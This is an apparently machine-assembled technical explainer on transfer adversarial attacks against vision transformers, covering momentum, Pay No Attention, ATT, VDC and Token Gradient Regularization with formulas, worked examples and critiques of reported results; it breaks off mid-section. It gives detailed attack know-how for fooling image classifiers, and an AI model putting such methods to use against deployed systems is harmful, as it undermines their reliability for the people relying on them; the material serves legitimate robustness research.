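# Attention and token gradient methods for transfer attacks from vision transformers

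## What is a transfer attack, and which parts of a vision transformer can it use?

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an image classifier get it wrong. Anyone with the classifier's weights can make one easily, because the gradient of the classifier's loss shows which way to change each pixel. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have those weights, so they compute the alteration on a different model whose weights they do have, then submit the altered image to the target classifier. This works often enough to be a security problem. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes it to different models learning similar decision boundaries around the same image.

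The attacker holds one model, the surrogate, and sends the finished image to another, the target. The attacker does not use the target's weights or gradients and does not need to send it any trial images first. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred transfer attacks. It distinguishes them from black-box attacks that repeatedly query the target and use the scores or labels it returns as guidance.

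The word "target" can refer to the model under attack or to the label the attacker wants it to give. An untargeted attack succeeds when the target model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives a particular wrong label that the attacker picked in advance, which is much harder. Most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues collect are untargeted.

How far may the attacker change the image? The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, caps the change to any single pixel value:

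$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The usual budget is 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. Every pixel may move, but none by more than that. The attack success rate is then the share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of adversarial images with } f(x^{adv}) \neq y}{\text{number of adversarial images}}$$

where $f$ is the target and $y$ the true label.

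### Iterative attacks and overfitting

Write $J(x, y)$ for the surrogate's loss on image $x$ with true label $y$, so that a higher loss means a worse prediction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of $J$ once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the whole budget in that direction. The basic iterative attack, which the literature calls I-FGSM or BIM, does the same in $T$ small steps of size $\alpha$, starting from the clean image:

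$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\right) \right\}$$

The clipping brings any pixel that has moved past the budget back to the limit. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, so ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16, and a pixel reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction.

The momentum attack (MI-FGSM), which Dong and colleagues introduced and on which most transformer-specific methods still build, replaces the current gradient with a running total:

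$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \right\}$$

The total starts at zero. Dividing by the norm puts the gradients on a common scale, since their size varies considerably between steps. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step. With $\mu = 0$ the method is the basic iterative attack, and with $\mu = 1$ it adds up all the normalised gradients so far. Dong and colleagues found that transfer peaks at about $\mu = 1$. A targeted attack flips the sign of the update to reduce the loss for the chosen label.

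Here are their success rates, in percent, with the convolutional network Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Basic iterative | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| Momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

The basic iterative attack fools its surrogate every time but transfers to other models less well than a single-step attack. It overfits to the surrogate, much as a model can memorise its training data. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, the basic attack's success on other models gradually fell.

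Their explanation is that each model's decision boundary has irregular regions that other models lack, and a greedy search gets caught in them. Momentum keeps successive updates pointing in similar directions, which they confirmed by measuring the angle between them, and this may carry the image past such regions. They also offer a second explanation, which could be true as well as the first. Steadier steps cancel each other less, so the total perturbation is larger (in the sum-of-squares sense) within the same per-pixel budget.

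Overfitting reduces transfer more when the surrogate and target differ in architecture. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic iterative attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fools ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 (another convolutional network) on 36.5%, and a vision transformer on 7.5%. Adding momentum roughly doubles the transformer figure, but only to 14.5%.

Researchers have proposed many other ways to improve transfer that don't consider the transformer architecture. Variance tuning corrects the gradient at each step by the difference between the average gradient at nearby points and the gradient at the current image. Input diversity, from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel positions.

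### The usual test

The set-up of Dong and colleagues has become the shared protocol. It uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 16, ten steps and a decay factor of 1.0. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied it to transformers, with images resized to 224 by 224 pixels. In 2026, Wang and colleagues kept the same budget, step size and number of steps, but allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) used 5,000 images instead of 1,000.

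With this protocol's 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Comparing two attacks on the same images reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a one-point lead on one target is still weak evidence.

The attack success rate can also mislead because it counts every wrong answer, including those the target would have given on the clean image. Dong and colleagues avoided this by choosing only images that all their models classify correctly. Without such a filter, even a useless attack gets a respectable score against an inaccurate target. In the tables of Wang and colleagues, a network trained on adversarial images misclassifies 39.7% of images under the basic iterative attack and 40.6% under the momentum attack. Because the rates are so similar for such different attacks, most of these errors are probably ones the network would make anyway.

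### An image's path through ViT-B/16

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer, ViT, comes in several sizes. The usual example in the attack literature is ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

The model splits a 224 × 224 image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token, also of length 768. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token, because otherwise it would treat the patches as an unordered set. It also adds a class token at the front of the sequence, making 197 tokens in total. The class token starts out the same for every image and belongs to no patch.

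An attacker can use the image patches, which exist before the network computes anything. For example, the PatchOut attack of Wei and colleagues changes only some of the patches at each step.

The tokens then pass through 12 blocks of identical design. With $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens that enter block $\ell$, each block computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

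Here LN is a normalisation layer, MSA is multi-head self-attention and MLP is a small two-layer network.

Self-attention is where tokens exchange information. From every token the model computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how closely $i$'s query matches $j$'s key. Stacking the vectors of all tokens into matrices $q$, $k$ and $v$, the attention map is

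$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q k^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

and the output is $Av$, a weighted average of values for each token. In ViT-B/16 the map has 197 rows and 197 columns, and each row sums to 1. A unit that computes one such map is a head. Every block has 12 heads, each with its own learned weights and vectors of length $D_h = 64$, and the block joins their outputs and projects them back to length 768. One image thus produces 144 attention maps.

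The attacker's gradient flows back through self-attention by two routes. One runs through the values $v$, and the other runs through the map $A$, because the tokens also determine the queries and keys that produce $A$. Wei and colleagues' Pay No Attention attack cuts the route through $A$. Other methods leave that route open but disturb the heads or the maps on the forward pass.

The MLP comes next and processes each token separately, expanding it from 768 numbers to 3,072, applying a nonlinear function, and shrinking it back to 768. All mixing between patches therefore happens in the attention layers. A ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas a convolutional network's layers are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related.

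The two "+" terms in the block equations are skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. If a layer computes $z + F(z)$, its derivative is $I + \partial F / \partial z$, so part of the gradient always bypasses $F$ during backpropagation. The Skip Gradient Method, a generic attack first developed for convolutional networks, multiplies the $\partial F / \partial z$ part by a factor below 1, which gives the bypass a larger share. Wei and colleagues use a factor of 0.5 on the MLPs when they combine this method with their own attack.

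Backpropagation passes one gradient vector per token back through the blocks, and an attack can also modify these token gradients. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) reduces their variance inside each block by damping and masking extreme values.

After block 12, the model normalises the class token once more and passes only that token to the classifier. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* that whatever the patch tokens gather in the last attention layer therefore has no effect on the prediction. An ordinary attack computes its loss from this final class token. But the class token has 768 numbers after every block, so an attacker can apply the same classifier at any depth, and Naseer and colleagues use the outputs from all 12 blocks in their attack.

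### Transformers without a permanent class token

Published tests rarely stop at ViT. They include several relatives, and some of these lack the parts that a given attack needs.

DeiT is the closest to the original ViT. According to *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but is trained on ImageNet alone, whereas the best ViT models needed up to 300 million private images. An optional version adds a distillation token beside the class token and trains it to reproduce the label from a teacher network.

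Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) argued in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* that ViT gives the same weights two conflicting jobs, guiding attention between patches and summarising the image for the classifier. Their model, CaiT, separates these jobs. Most of its layers process only patch tokens. The class token is added for the last layers, typically two, in which the patch tokens no longer change. An attack on class tokens therefore has very few to use in CaiT.

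PiT, by Heo and colleagues, shrinks the token grid as a convolutional network would. PiT-B goes from 31 by 31 tokens to 16 by 16 and then 8 by 8, while the token length grows from 256 to 512 to 1,024. PiT keeps a class token and resizes it at every pooling step, so Wei and colleagues are a little unfair to name PiT-B as an example of a model with "few or even no class tokens". The classifier takes 1,024 numbers, so without an adapter it can use the class token only from the last four of PiT-B's 13 blocks.

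Visformer has no class token. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) designed it by converting a DeiT step by step into a ResNet-50, measuring accuracy along the way and keeping the changes that helped. One change replaced the class token with an average of all the patch features at the end, as in convolutional networks. The design also uses convolutions and builds up its patches in stages.

*Swin Transformer* (2021) computes attention only within local windows, which shift between layers, so no attention map in its early layers spans the whole image. It also averages its tokens instead of using a class token, as *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) notes. Naseer and colleagues suggest that their attack can use the average of the patch tokens when a model has no class token. Cutting the attention gradient requires no such substitution, since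 all five models have attention maps of some kind.

### The weak transfer of 2021

An attacker can run the momentum attack on a transformer as it is. Several groups, including Mahmood and colleagues, tried this in 2021 and reported that perturbations from vision transformers transfer poorly, especially to convolutional networks, and that those from large transformers transfer no better than those from small ones.

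Naseer and colleagues ran the momentum attack on DeiT models of different sizes and tested the resulting images on ResNet-152. Images made on DeiT-T, which has 5 million parameters, fooled ResNet-152 45.56% of the time, compared with 44.66% for images made on DeiT-B, which has 86 million.

That gap of 0.9 points is about what chance could produce even with 5,000 images, and DeiT-B was ahead by a fraction of a point against two other convolutional targets, so these results don't show that size hurts transfer to convolutional networks under this attack. They do leave unexplained why DeiT-B, which is far more accurate than DeiT-T and some 17 times larger, was no better as a surrogate against these targets. Under the same attack, images made with MNASNet, a small convolutional network designed for phones, fooled ResNet-152 54.34% of the time, though MNASNet had the advantage of being convolutional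 itself. The loss with size was clearer against other transformers, though not all of them. From DeiT-T to DeiT-B, success fell from 63.84% to 57.48% against the large ViT-L and from 96.44% to 84.74% against the small ViT-S, but it rose against T2T-24.

Techniques developed for convolutional networks do not reliably improve attacks from vision transformers. Wei and colleagues tried the translation-invariant attack, which smooths the gradient on the theory that small shifts of an image hardly affect a classifier. Averaged over four transformer surrogates, it did better than the basic iterative attack on all seven convolutional targets but worse on all eight transformers. They attribute the worse results to the transformer architecture, which has much less built-in translation invariance.

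Naseer and colleagues argued that attacks from vision transformers transfer poorly because the standard attack is weak, not because the transformers' features are. If transformers relied on features that other models do not share, a better algorithm would not help much. The standard attack differentiates the loss only at the last class token and makes no direct use of the information about the image in earlier blocks. Wei and colleagues also blamed the attack, but they argued that the gradient through the attention maps ties the perturbation to peculiarities of a single model.

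## What happens when the gradient through the attention map is cut?

The Pay No Attention attack (PNA) is an ordinary gradient attack, except that it treats every attention map as a constant during backpropagation, so no gradient flows through the queries and keys. Wei and colleagues introduced it with PatchOut as a "dual attack", but it also works alone.

Cutting the gradient leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the surrogate computes the same attention maps, prediction and loss for a given image. The cut changes only the direction in which the attack moves the pixels. At the next step, the surrogate recomputes the maps from the altered image.

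### The two parts of the derivative

Write a head's output as $Z' = AV$, with values $V = ZW^V$. Both factors depend on the incoming tokens $Z$, so by the product rule a small change $dZ$ has two effects:

$$dZ' = \underbrace{A\,(dZ)\,W^V}_{\text{value path}} \;+\; \underbrace{(dA)\,ZW^V}_{\text{attention path}}$$

In the value path, the contents of the tokens change while the mixing weights stay fixed, and in the attention path the reverse is true. PNA sets $dA = 0$, which leaves only the value path.

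To see what this throws away, write $S_{ij}$ for the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ before the softmax, $v_j$ for the value of token $j$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $z'_i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial S_{ij}} = A_{ij}\; g_i \cdot (v_j - z'_i)$$

An ordinary attack uses this signal to redirect the surrogate's attention. It raises the score of any token whose value would increase the loss more than the current mixture does. Tokens with almost no weight contribute almost nothing to the signal because of the factor $A_{ij}$. PNA doesn't use the signal, so its perturbations shift the attention maps only as a side effect.

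### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose a head has two tokens that are single numbers, 1 and 3, and its query, key and value weights are all 1. The first token's scores are 1 × 1 = 1 for itself and 1 × 3 = 3 for the second token. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.119 and 0.881, so the first token's output is 0.119 × 1 + 0.881 × 3 = 2.762.

Here is how that output responds to each token:

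| Derivative with respect to | Value path | Attention path | Full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (1) | 0.119 | 0.210 | 0.329 |
| Second token (3) | 0.881 | 0.210 | 1.091 |

The gradient through the value path equals the attention weights. The gradient through the attention path is positive for the second token because raising that token makes it match the first token's query better, which moves weight from the value 1 to the value 3. For the first token, two effects partly cancel. A larger query shifts weight to the second token (+0.420), but a larger key makes the first token match itself better (−0.210).

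PNA leaves a derivative of 0.119 for the first token and 0.881 for the second. It removes nearly two thirds of the first token's derivative but less than a fifth of the second token's, so the second token's derivative is now 7.4 times as large as the first's, up from 3.3 times.

Cutting the attention path doesn't change any gradient signs in this example, but it can, and that matters to an attack that keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. With tokens 3 and 4 instead, the first token's value path is 0.047 and its attention path is −0.090, for a full derivative of −0.043. To increase the output, an ordinary attack would lower the first token, while PNA, which uses only the value path, would raise it. PNA's move is wrong on the surrogate. The method accepts some of these errors on the assumption that the moves it gives up would not have worked on other models anyway.

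### Wei and colleagues' experiments

Wei and colleagues split the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and either kept or cut the gradient through the attention maps in each group, which gives eight combinations. They ran the basic iterative attack with each combination on 2,000 images, using ten steps and the usual perturbation budget. The attack's success rate on other models fell as they kept more of this gradient, from 42.47% with it cut in all three groups to 29.92% with it kept in all three.

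Their ablation study, which adds and removes the parts of the dual attack one at a time, uses the same surrogate and also 2,000 images. It has no momentum. These are the average success rates, in percent, for PNA alone:

| Targets | Basic iterative attack | With PNA |
|---|---|---|
| Other vision transformers | 26.97 | 42.47 |
| Ordinary CNNs | 10.63 | 18.75 |
| Defended CNNs | 5.50 | 10.97 |

The paper gives a starting figure of 29.92% in its introduction but 26.97% in its ablation, and doesn't explain the difference. The figure with PNA is 42.47% in both experiments, so the gain on transformers is either 12.55 or 15.50 points. Either gain is far too large to be chance.

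Adding PNA to an attack that already uses PatchOut and a term that favours larger perturbations also raises the success rate, from 48.82% to 59.15% on transformers, from 24.55% to 36.23% on ordinary CNNs and from 14.67% to 23.87% on defended CNNs. For both kinds of CNN, the gain in percentage points is larger than when PNA is used alone.

### Does the gain survive momentum?

The ablation does not show whether PNA helps an attack that already has momentum. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) includes this comparison among the baselines for its own attack, using 1,000 images and the same momentum for every method. The table shows average success rates in percent, excluding the surrogate. The CNN columns cover four ordinary and three defended networks.

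| Surrogate | Transformers, momentum | Transformers, momentum + PNA | CNNs, momentum | CNNs, momentum + PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9 | 62.8 | 24.9 | 33.4 |
| PiT-B | 36.7 | 63.9 | 25.6 | 44.2 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 44.7 |
| Visformer-S | 42.5 | 54.9 | 32.1 | 40.7 |

PNA does better than plain momentum on all 56 pairs of surrogate and target behind these averages. For three of the four surrogates, the gain is 9 to 13 points against transformers and 8 or 9 against CNNs. For PiT-B, the gains are 27 and 19 points, which move it from the worst surrogate against transformers to the second best.

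PNA doesn't replace momentum, though. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, momentum alone fools the four ordinary CNNs about 29% of the time in these tests, while Wei and colleagues got 18.75% from PNA alone. The two papers used different images, but that probably doesn't explain a ten-point gap.

Variance tuning, a generic method, is a tougher comparison for PNA. In the same tables, its success rate against transformers is about level with PNA's when the surrogate is ViT-B/16 (62.4% to 62.8%) or Visformer-S (55.2% to 54.9%), slightly lower with CaiT-S/24, and 13 points lower with PiT-B. Against CNNs, variance tuning is slightly ahead with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, at 36.0% to 33.4%. So using knowledge of the transformer architecture doesn't consistently give a higher success rate than a generic method here. PNA does take less computation, because unlike variance tuning it doesn't need extra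 gradients at nearby points in every step.

### Are attention gradients really the problem?

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that attention gradients make the attack overfit to the surrogate's attention patterns. The other is that they make the perturbations on different patches depend on each other, which earlier work on CNNs had found to be associated with poor transfer.

The overfitting explanation fits the eight-path experiment, where success on other models fell as more attention gradient came through. But the paper has no evidence on attention itself, such as a comparison of attention gradients between models. Success on the surrogate doesn't help settle the matter either. In the tests of Ming and colleagues, both the plain momentum attack and PNA fool their own surrogates at least 99.7% of the time, so the results can't show whether the attention path helps there.

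The interaction explanation is more specific. Two patches interact if the change in loss from perturbing both differs from the sum of the changes from perturbing each alone. The Shapley interaction index, which Wei and colleagues cite as the measure, averages this difference over the possible sets of other perturbed patches.

There is a decent mathematical reason to expect PNA to affect interactions. With a frozen attention map, a head's output is linear in its tokens, so the effects of changing two tokens add up, which is no longer true when the map changes with the tokens. PNA therefore follows the gradient of a network whose attention layers create no interactions of their own.

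However, the value path still mixes the patches, and the nonlinear MLPs can then make them interact. The finished image also goes through real networks, whose attention maps change with the input. Only an experiment could show whether PNA's perturbations have weaker interactions, and Wei and colleagues do not report one.

The paper's own results table contains indirect evidence against this explanation. The Interaction-Reduced attack (IR) adds a penalty on interactions to the attack's objective. Averaged over eight transformer targets and several surrogates, IR succeeds 27.1% of the time and the basic iterative attack 26.2%. Against the seven CNNs, the figures are 11.1% and 10.8%. If interactions were the main reason ordinary attacks transfer poorly, IR should recover a good part of PNA's gain, but it improves on the basic attack by less than a percentage point in both cases.

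This doesn't refute the interaction explanation, because IR may simply be ineffective. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, IR hardly improves on the momentum attack even when the surrogate is a ResNet-50. It fools VGG-16 59.4% of the time, versus 57.9% for momentum alone, and its lead on the vision transformer is only 0.3 points. A direct test would measure interactions in perturbations made with and without PNA. Until someone runs that test, the interaction explanation is plausible but has no good evidence to support it.

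### How deep should the cut go?

PNA cuts the gradient through the attention map in every block. Ming and colleagues thought this was more than necessary. They cite earlier work for the view that shallow layers use generic properties of attention and deep layers use model-specific ones. If that is right, the gradient should be cut in the deep layers.

Their attack, Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT), multiplies the gradient through the attention module of block $l$ by a truncation factor:

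$$\tau^{(l)} \begin{cases} > 0 & \text{for } l \le l' \\ = 0 & \text{for } l > l' \end{cases}$$

Beyond block $l'$, ATT cuts the gradient through the attention map, as PNA does. Queries and keys affect a head's output only through the map, so in those blocks only the values receive a gradient. In the shallower blocks, ATT weakens the attention gradient but does not remove it. ATT also scales the gradients of the MLP and of the layer that computes queries, keys and values, and the attention factor is smaller than the larger of those two factors. Because ATT also rescales extreme token gradients and drops patches, its overall lead over PNA is only weak evidence about the effect of the cut's depth.

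Ming and colleagues varied the depth separately. ViT-B/16, PiT-B and CaiT-S/24 each did best with some layers truncated, while Visformer-S did best with none. They attribute this to Visformer-S being a shallow model, for which scaling the attention gradient was enough to prevent overfitting. Visformer-S is also partly convolutional, so it may have less attention gradient to cut.

The differences are tiny, however. The choice of depth changed the success rate by at most 0.9 points for ViT-B/16, 0.6 for PiT-B, 1.6 for CaiT-S/24 and 1.0 for Visformer-S, since those are the full ranges of the charts' vertical axes. Each depth was also chosen by its success rate, apparently on the same targets used for the reported results, which favours settings that did well by chance. A claim such as "deep models need truncation" therefore rests on differences of about a point, after a search for the best setting.

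This result probably differs from the eight-path experiment, in which closing the attention path gained more than 12 points, because the two experiments had different baselines. Wei and colleagues compared a closed path with a fully open one. ATT has already weakened the attention gradient before the cut, so cutting it completely removes little more.

Visformer-S did best without truncation inside ATT. Yet in the same paper's tables, PNA, which cuts the gradient through the attention map in every layer, raises its success rate against transformers from 42.5% with plain momentum to 54.9%. Full-strength attention gradients therefore seem to hurt transfer from Visformer-S too, but weakening them works at least as well as removing them when the rest of ATT is in place.

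Another of the paper's ablations casts doubt on the idea that attention is uniquely responsible for overfitting. Ming and colleagues applied their gradient changes to one module at a time. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, changing only the attention gradients gave 70.4% success on transformers, changing only the query, key and value layer gave 68.8%, and changing only the MLPs gave 67.8%. On CaiT-S/24, changing the MLPs gave a higher success rate than changing attention, 85.0% versus 82.8%, which Ming and colleagues call unexpected. These changes include rescaling as well as truncation, so they don't isolate the effect of cutting the gradient. But if overfitting came mainly from the attention maps, one would expect changing the attention gradients to have a much larger advantage over changing the other modules.

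Later work has adopted partial cutting but hasn't settled at what depth to cut. *TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) sets the attention gradient to zero from a threshold block onwards and tunes that threshold, along with several other settings, separately for each surrogate. Its main ablation can't show what the threshold contributes, because it switches a different component, token-by-token gradient scaling, on and off. Its success rates for PNA and plain momentum match those of Ming and colleagues to the decimal, so they don't count as a second measurement of PNA's gain.

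The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests ATT only as a complete method. It includes neither PNA without PatchOut nor a plain momentum attack from the ViT surrogate, and an independent estimate of what the cut adds would need both.

Attackers can also weaken the attention gradient without directly changing backpropagation. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) diversifies the attention maps on the forward pass. Wang and colleagues note that this weakens gradients on the backward pass.

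### An attack that sends more attention gradient back

The Virtual Dense Connection attack (VDC) adds more attention gradients and transfers well, which would be unexpected if attention gradients harmed transfer.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, first scaled down the gradient of each component of a vision transformer in turn to see how much transfer depended on it. They found that the skip connections mattered most, and concluded that gradients from deeper blocks are useful and that an attack should deliver more of them to the earlier parts of the network.

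VDC rewrites the network with extra connections between blocks. The connections are "virtual" because they leave the forward pass unchanged. On the backward pass, they carry gradients from deeper attention maps and MLPs. Zhang and colleagues report that VDC improves on the best earlier attacks by 8.2% for transfer between transformers and by 7.2% for transfer from transformers to CNNs.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes VDC as well. These are average success rates, in percent, with a ViT as the surrogate:

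| Attack | PiT, Visformer and Swin | Four ordinary CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| VDC | 68.7 | 63.9 |
| ATT | 75.0 | 70.1 |

VDC beats PNA by about 9 points on transformers and 6 on CNNs, even though PNA is combined with PatchOut. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that attention gradients hurt transfer. ATT, which cuts and weakens those gradients, beats VDC, but it also changes several other things.

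The results could be reconciled if the path a gradient takes back to the input matters more than where it starts. In an ordinary backward pass, a gradient from a deep attention map must travel through all the attention layers below it, and each layer can make it more specific to the surrogate. A virtual connection could let the gradient bypass much of that path. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding about skip connections, but it is a guess. VDC also carries extra gradient from the MLPs, which may account for some or all of its lead. Comparing a version of VDC that carries only the attention gradients with one that carries only the MLP gradients would separate the two effects.

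## Does damping extreme token gradients help, and why?

PNA removes one path from the backward pass and leaves the others unchanged, while Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) weakens every path except the skip connections and removes the most extreme gradient values from the paths it weakens. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, which introduced TGR in 2023, argues that a few tokens with unusually large gradients dominate an ordinary attack, and that these gradients tend to reflect quirks of the surrogate model.

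### How TGR edits the gradient

TGR leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass, it edits the gradient at three places in every block: the attention map, the layer that computes queries, keys and values (the QKV layer), and the MLP. At each place it takes three steps:

1. Multiply the gradient by a fixed factor, which is 0.25 for the attention map and the MLP and 0.75 for the QKV layer.
2. Find the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values, with $k = 1$ by default.
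3. Set the gradient to zero for the tokens that hold those values.

In the attention map, each value belongs to a pair of tokens, so for an extreme value in row $i$ and column $j$, TGR zeroes all of row $i$ and all of column $j$. With $k = 1$ there are two extreme values, so TGR zeroes at most two rows and two columns of ViT-B/16's map, or 784 of its 38,809 values (about 2%). At the QKV layer and the MLP, it zeroes about 1% of the values.

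When TGR zeroes a token's gradient at an MLP, the attack can still perturb the corresponding patch because the token also receives a gradient through the skip connection around the MLP. TGR removes only that MLP's contribution to the gradient.

The paper is ambiguous about two details. It defines extreme tokens by the top and bottom gradient "magnitude", but the value with the smallest magnitude is already close to zero, so removing it would do almost nothing. The method makes more sense if "smallest" means most negative. The text also describes ranking each channel separately (a channel is one of the 768 numbers in a token), while the pseudocode zeroes whole tokens.

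Here is an example with four tokens and two channels at an MLP, taking "smallest" to mean most negative:

| Token | Gradient | After scaling by 0.25 | Extremes zeroed in each channel | Extreme tokens zeroed whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 2) | (2, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −6) | (0.25, −1.5) | (0.25, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−4, 1) | (−1, 0.25) | (0, 0.25) | (−1, 0.25) |
| 4 | (2, 4) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) |

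Both versions zero four of the eight numbers. Working channel by channel leaves nothing larger than 0.5, while zeroing whole tokens leaves a −1 and a 1. At full size, the two versions also zero equally many values, but only the channel-by-channel version is sure to zero the outliers in every channel. This is probably the intended version, since the text describes it for all three places, and Ming and colleagues also read TGR this way when they built on it.

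### How much does TGR gain?

With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, TGR raises the average success rate on seven other transformers from 49.9% for plain momentum to 69.8%. In the paper's component ablation, the corresponding averages are 56.2% and 73.6% because they include ViT-B/16 itself, which both attacks fool every time. The table below excludes the surrogate from each average, assuming that every version of the attack fools it 100% of the time.

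| Where TGR edits the gradient | Other transformers | Ordinary CNNs | Defended CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (momentum only) | 49.9 | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| Attention map | 62.7 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| QKV layer | 59.0 | 33.7 | 23.1 |
| MLP | 51.2 | 30.0 | 19.9 |
| Attention map and QKV layer | 65.4 | 40.0 | 27.3 |
| Attention map and MLP | 64.9 | 39.4 | 26.6 |
| QKV layer and MLP | 61.1 | 35.5 | 23.7 |
| All three | 69.8 | 42.7 | 29.3 |

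Of the three places where TGR edits gradients, the attention map matters most. But editing only the attention map does no better than PNA, which gets 62.8% on the same transformers and is slightly ahead on both kinds of CNN. So weakening the gradient through the map and removing its extremes seems to help about as much as discarding that gradient. TGR's lead over PNA comes from its edits in the other two places. The MLP edit adds just over 1 point on its own, but 4.4 points when added to the other two edits.

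TGR also beats PNA against transformer targets with each of the other three surrogates, by 14.8 points with PiT-B, 5.6 with CaiT-S/24 and 7.8 with Visformer-S. The paper's headline gain of 8.8% is the average of these three leads and the 7-point lead with ViT-B/16.

### Does lower variance explain the gain?

The TGR paper attributes the gain to reduced gradient variance. It argues that high variance makes the attack overfit to the surrogate, and that existing methods control variance only at the input, while TGR controls it inside every block.

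The argument uses "variance" for two different things. Variance tuning deals with how much the gradient changes between nearby images. If it changes a lot, the current gradient is unreliable, so there is a clear reason to average. TGR reduces the spread of gradient values across tokens within a single image, which can be large simply because the object fills only a few patches. The paper cites the work on variance tuning to support its claim that extreme token gradients are unstable and specific to one model, but it doesn't measure either property.

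It does measure the spread, on 100 images with ViT-B/16. Here are the results beside each attack's average success rate:

| Attack | Variance, deep blocks | Middle blocks | Shallow blocks | Average | Success on transformers (%) | Success on CNNs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 7.5 | 37.6 | 70.9 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 24.9 |
| Variance tuning | 4.0 | 19.1 | 34.0 | 19.1 | 62.4 | 36.0 |
| TGR | 1.7 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 69.8 | 36.9 |

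Against transformers, lower variance goes with higher success, though three attacks are too few to establish much. Against CNNs, the pattern breaks down. TGR's variance is less than a quarter of variance tuning's, yet its success rate is only 0.9 points higher.

A more basic problem with these measurements is that scaling alone reduces variance. Multiplying the whole gradient by 0.25 would divide its variance by 16, from 38.7 to 2.4, which is lower than the 4.4 that TGR reaches. This would not affect the attack, because the momentum attack normalises the gradient and then keeps only its signs. In the example above, scaling alone reduces the variance of the first channel from 18.2 to 1.1, before TGR zeroes anything.

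One fairer measure, which ignores overall size, is how much the gradient's variance grows from the deep blocks to the shallow ones. It grows by a factor of 9.5 under momentum, 8.5 under variance tuning and 3.9 under TGR, so TGR makes the gradient more even from block to block. But the scaling could also explain this, since each block adds less to the gradient when TGR weakens its layers.

### Scaling or zeroing?

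TGR's scaling does change the attack, because it doesn't apply to the skip connections. Write $M$ for the derivative of a block's MLP, $V$ for that of the value path and $T$ for that of the attention path. Leaving out the zeroing, TGR replaces the derivative of the block as follows:

$$(I + M)(I + V + T) \;\longrightarrow\; (I + 0.25\,M)(I + 0.75\,V + 0.19\,T)$$

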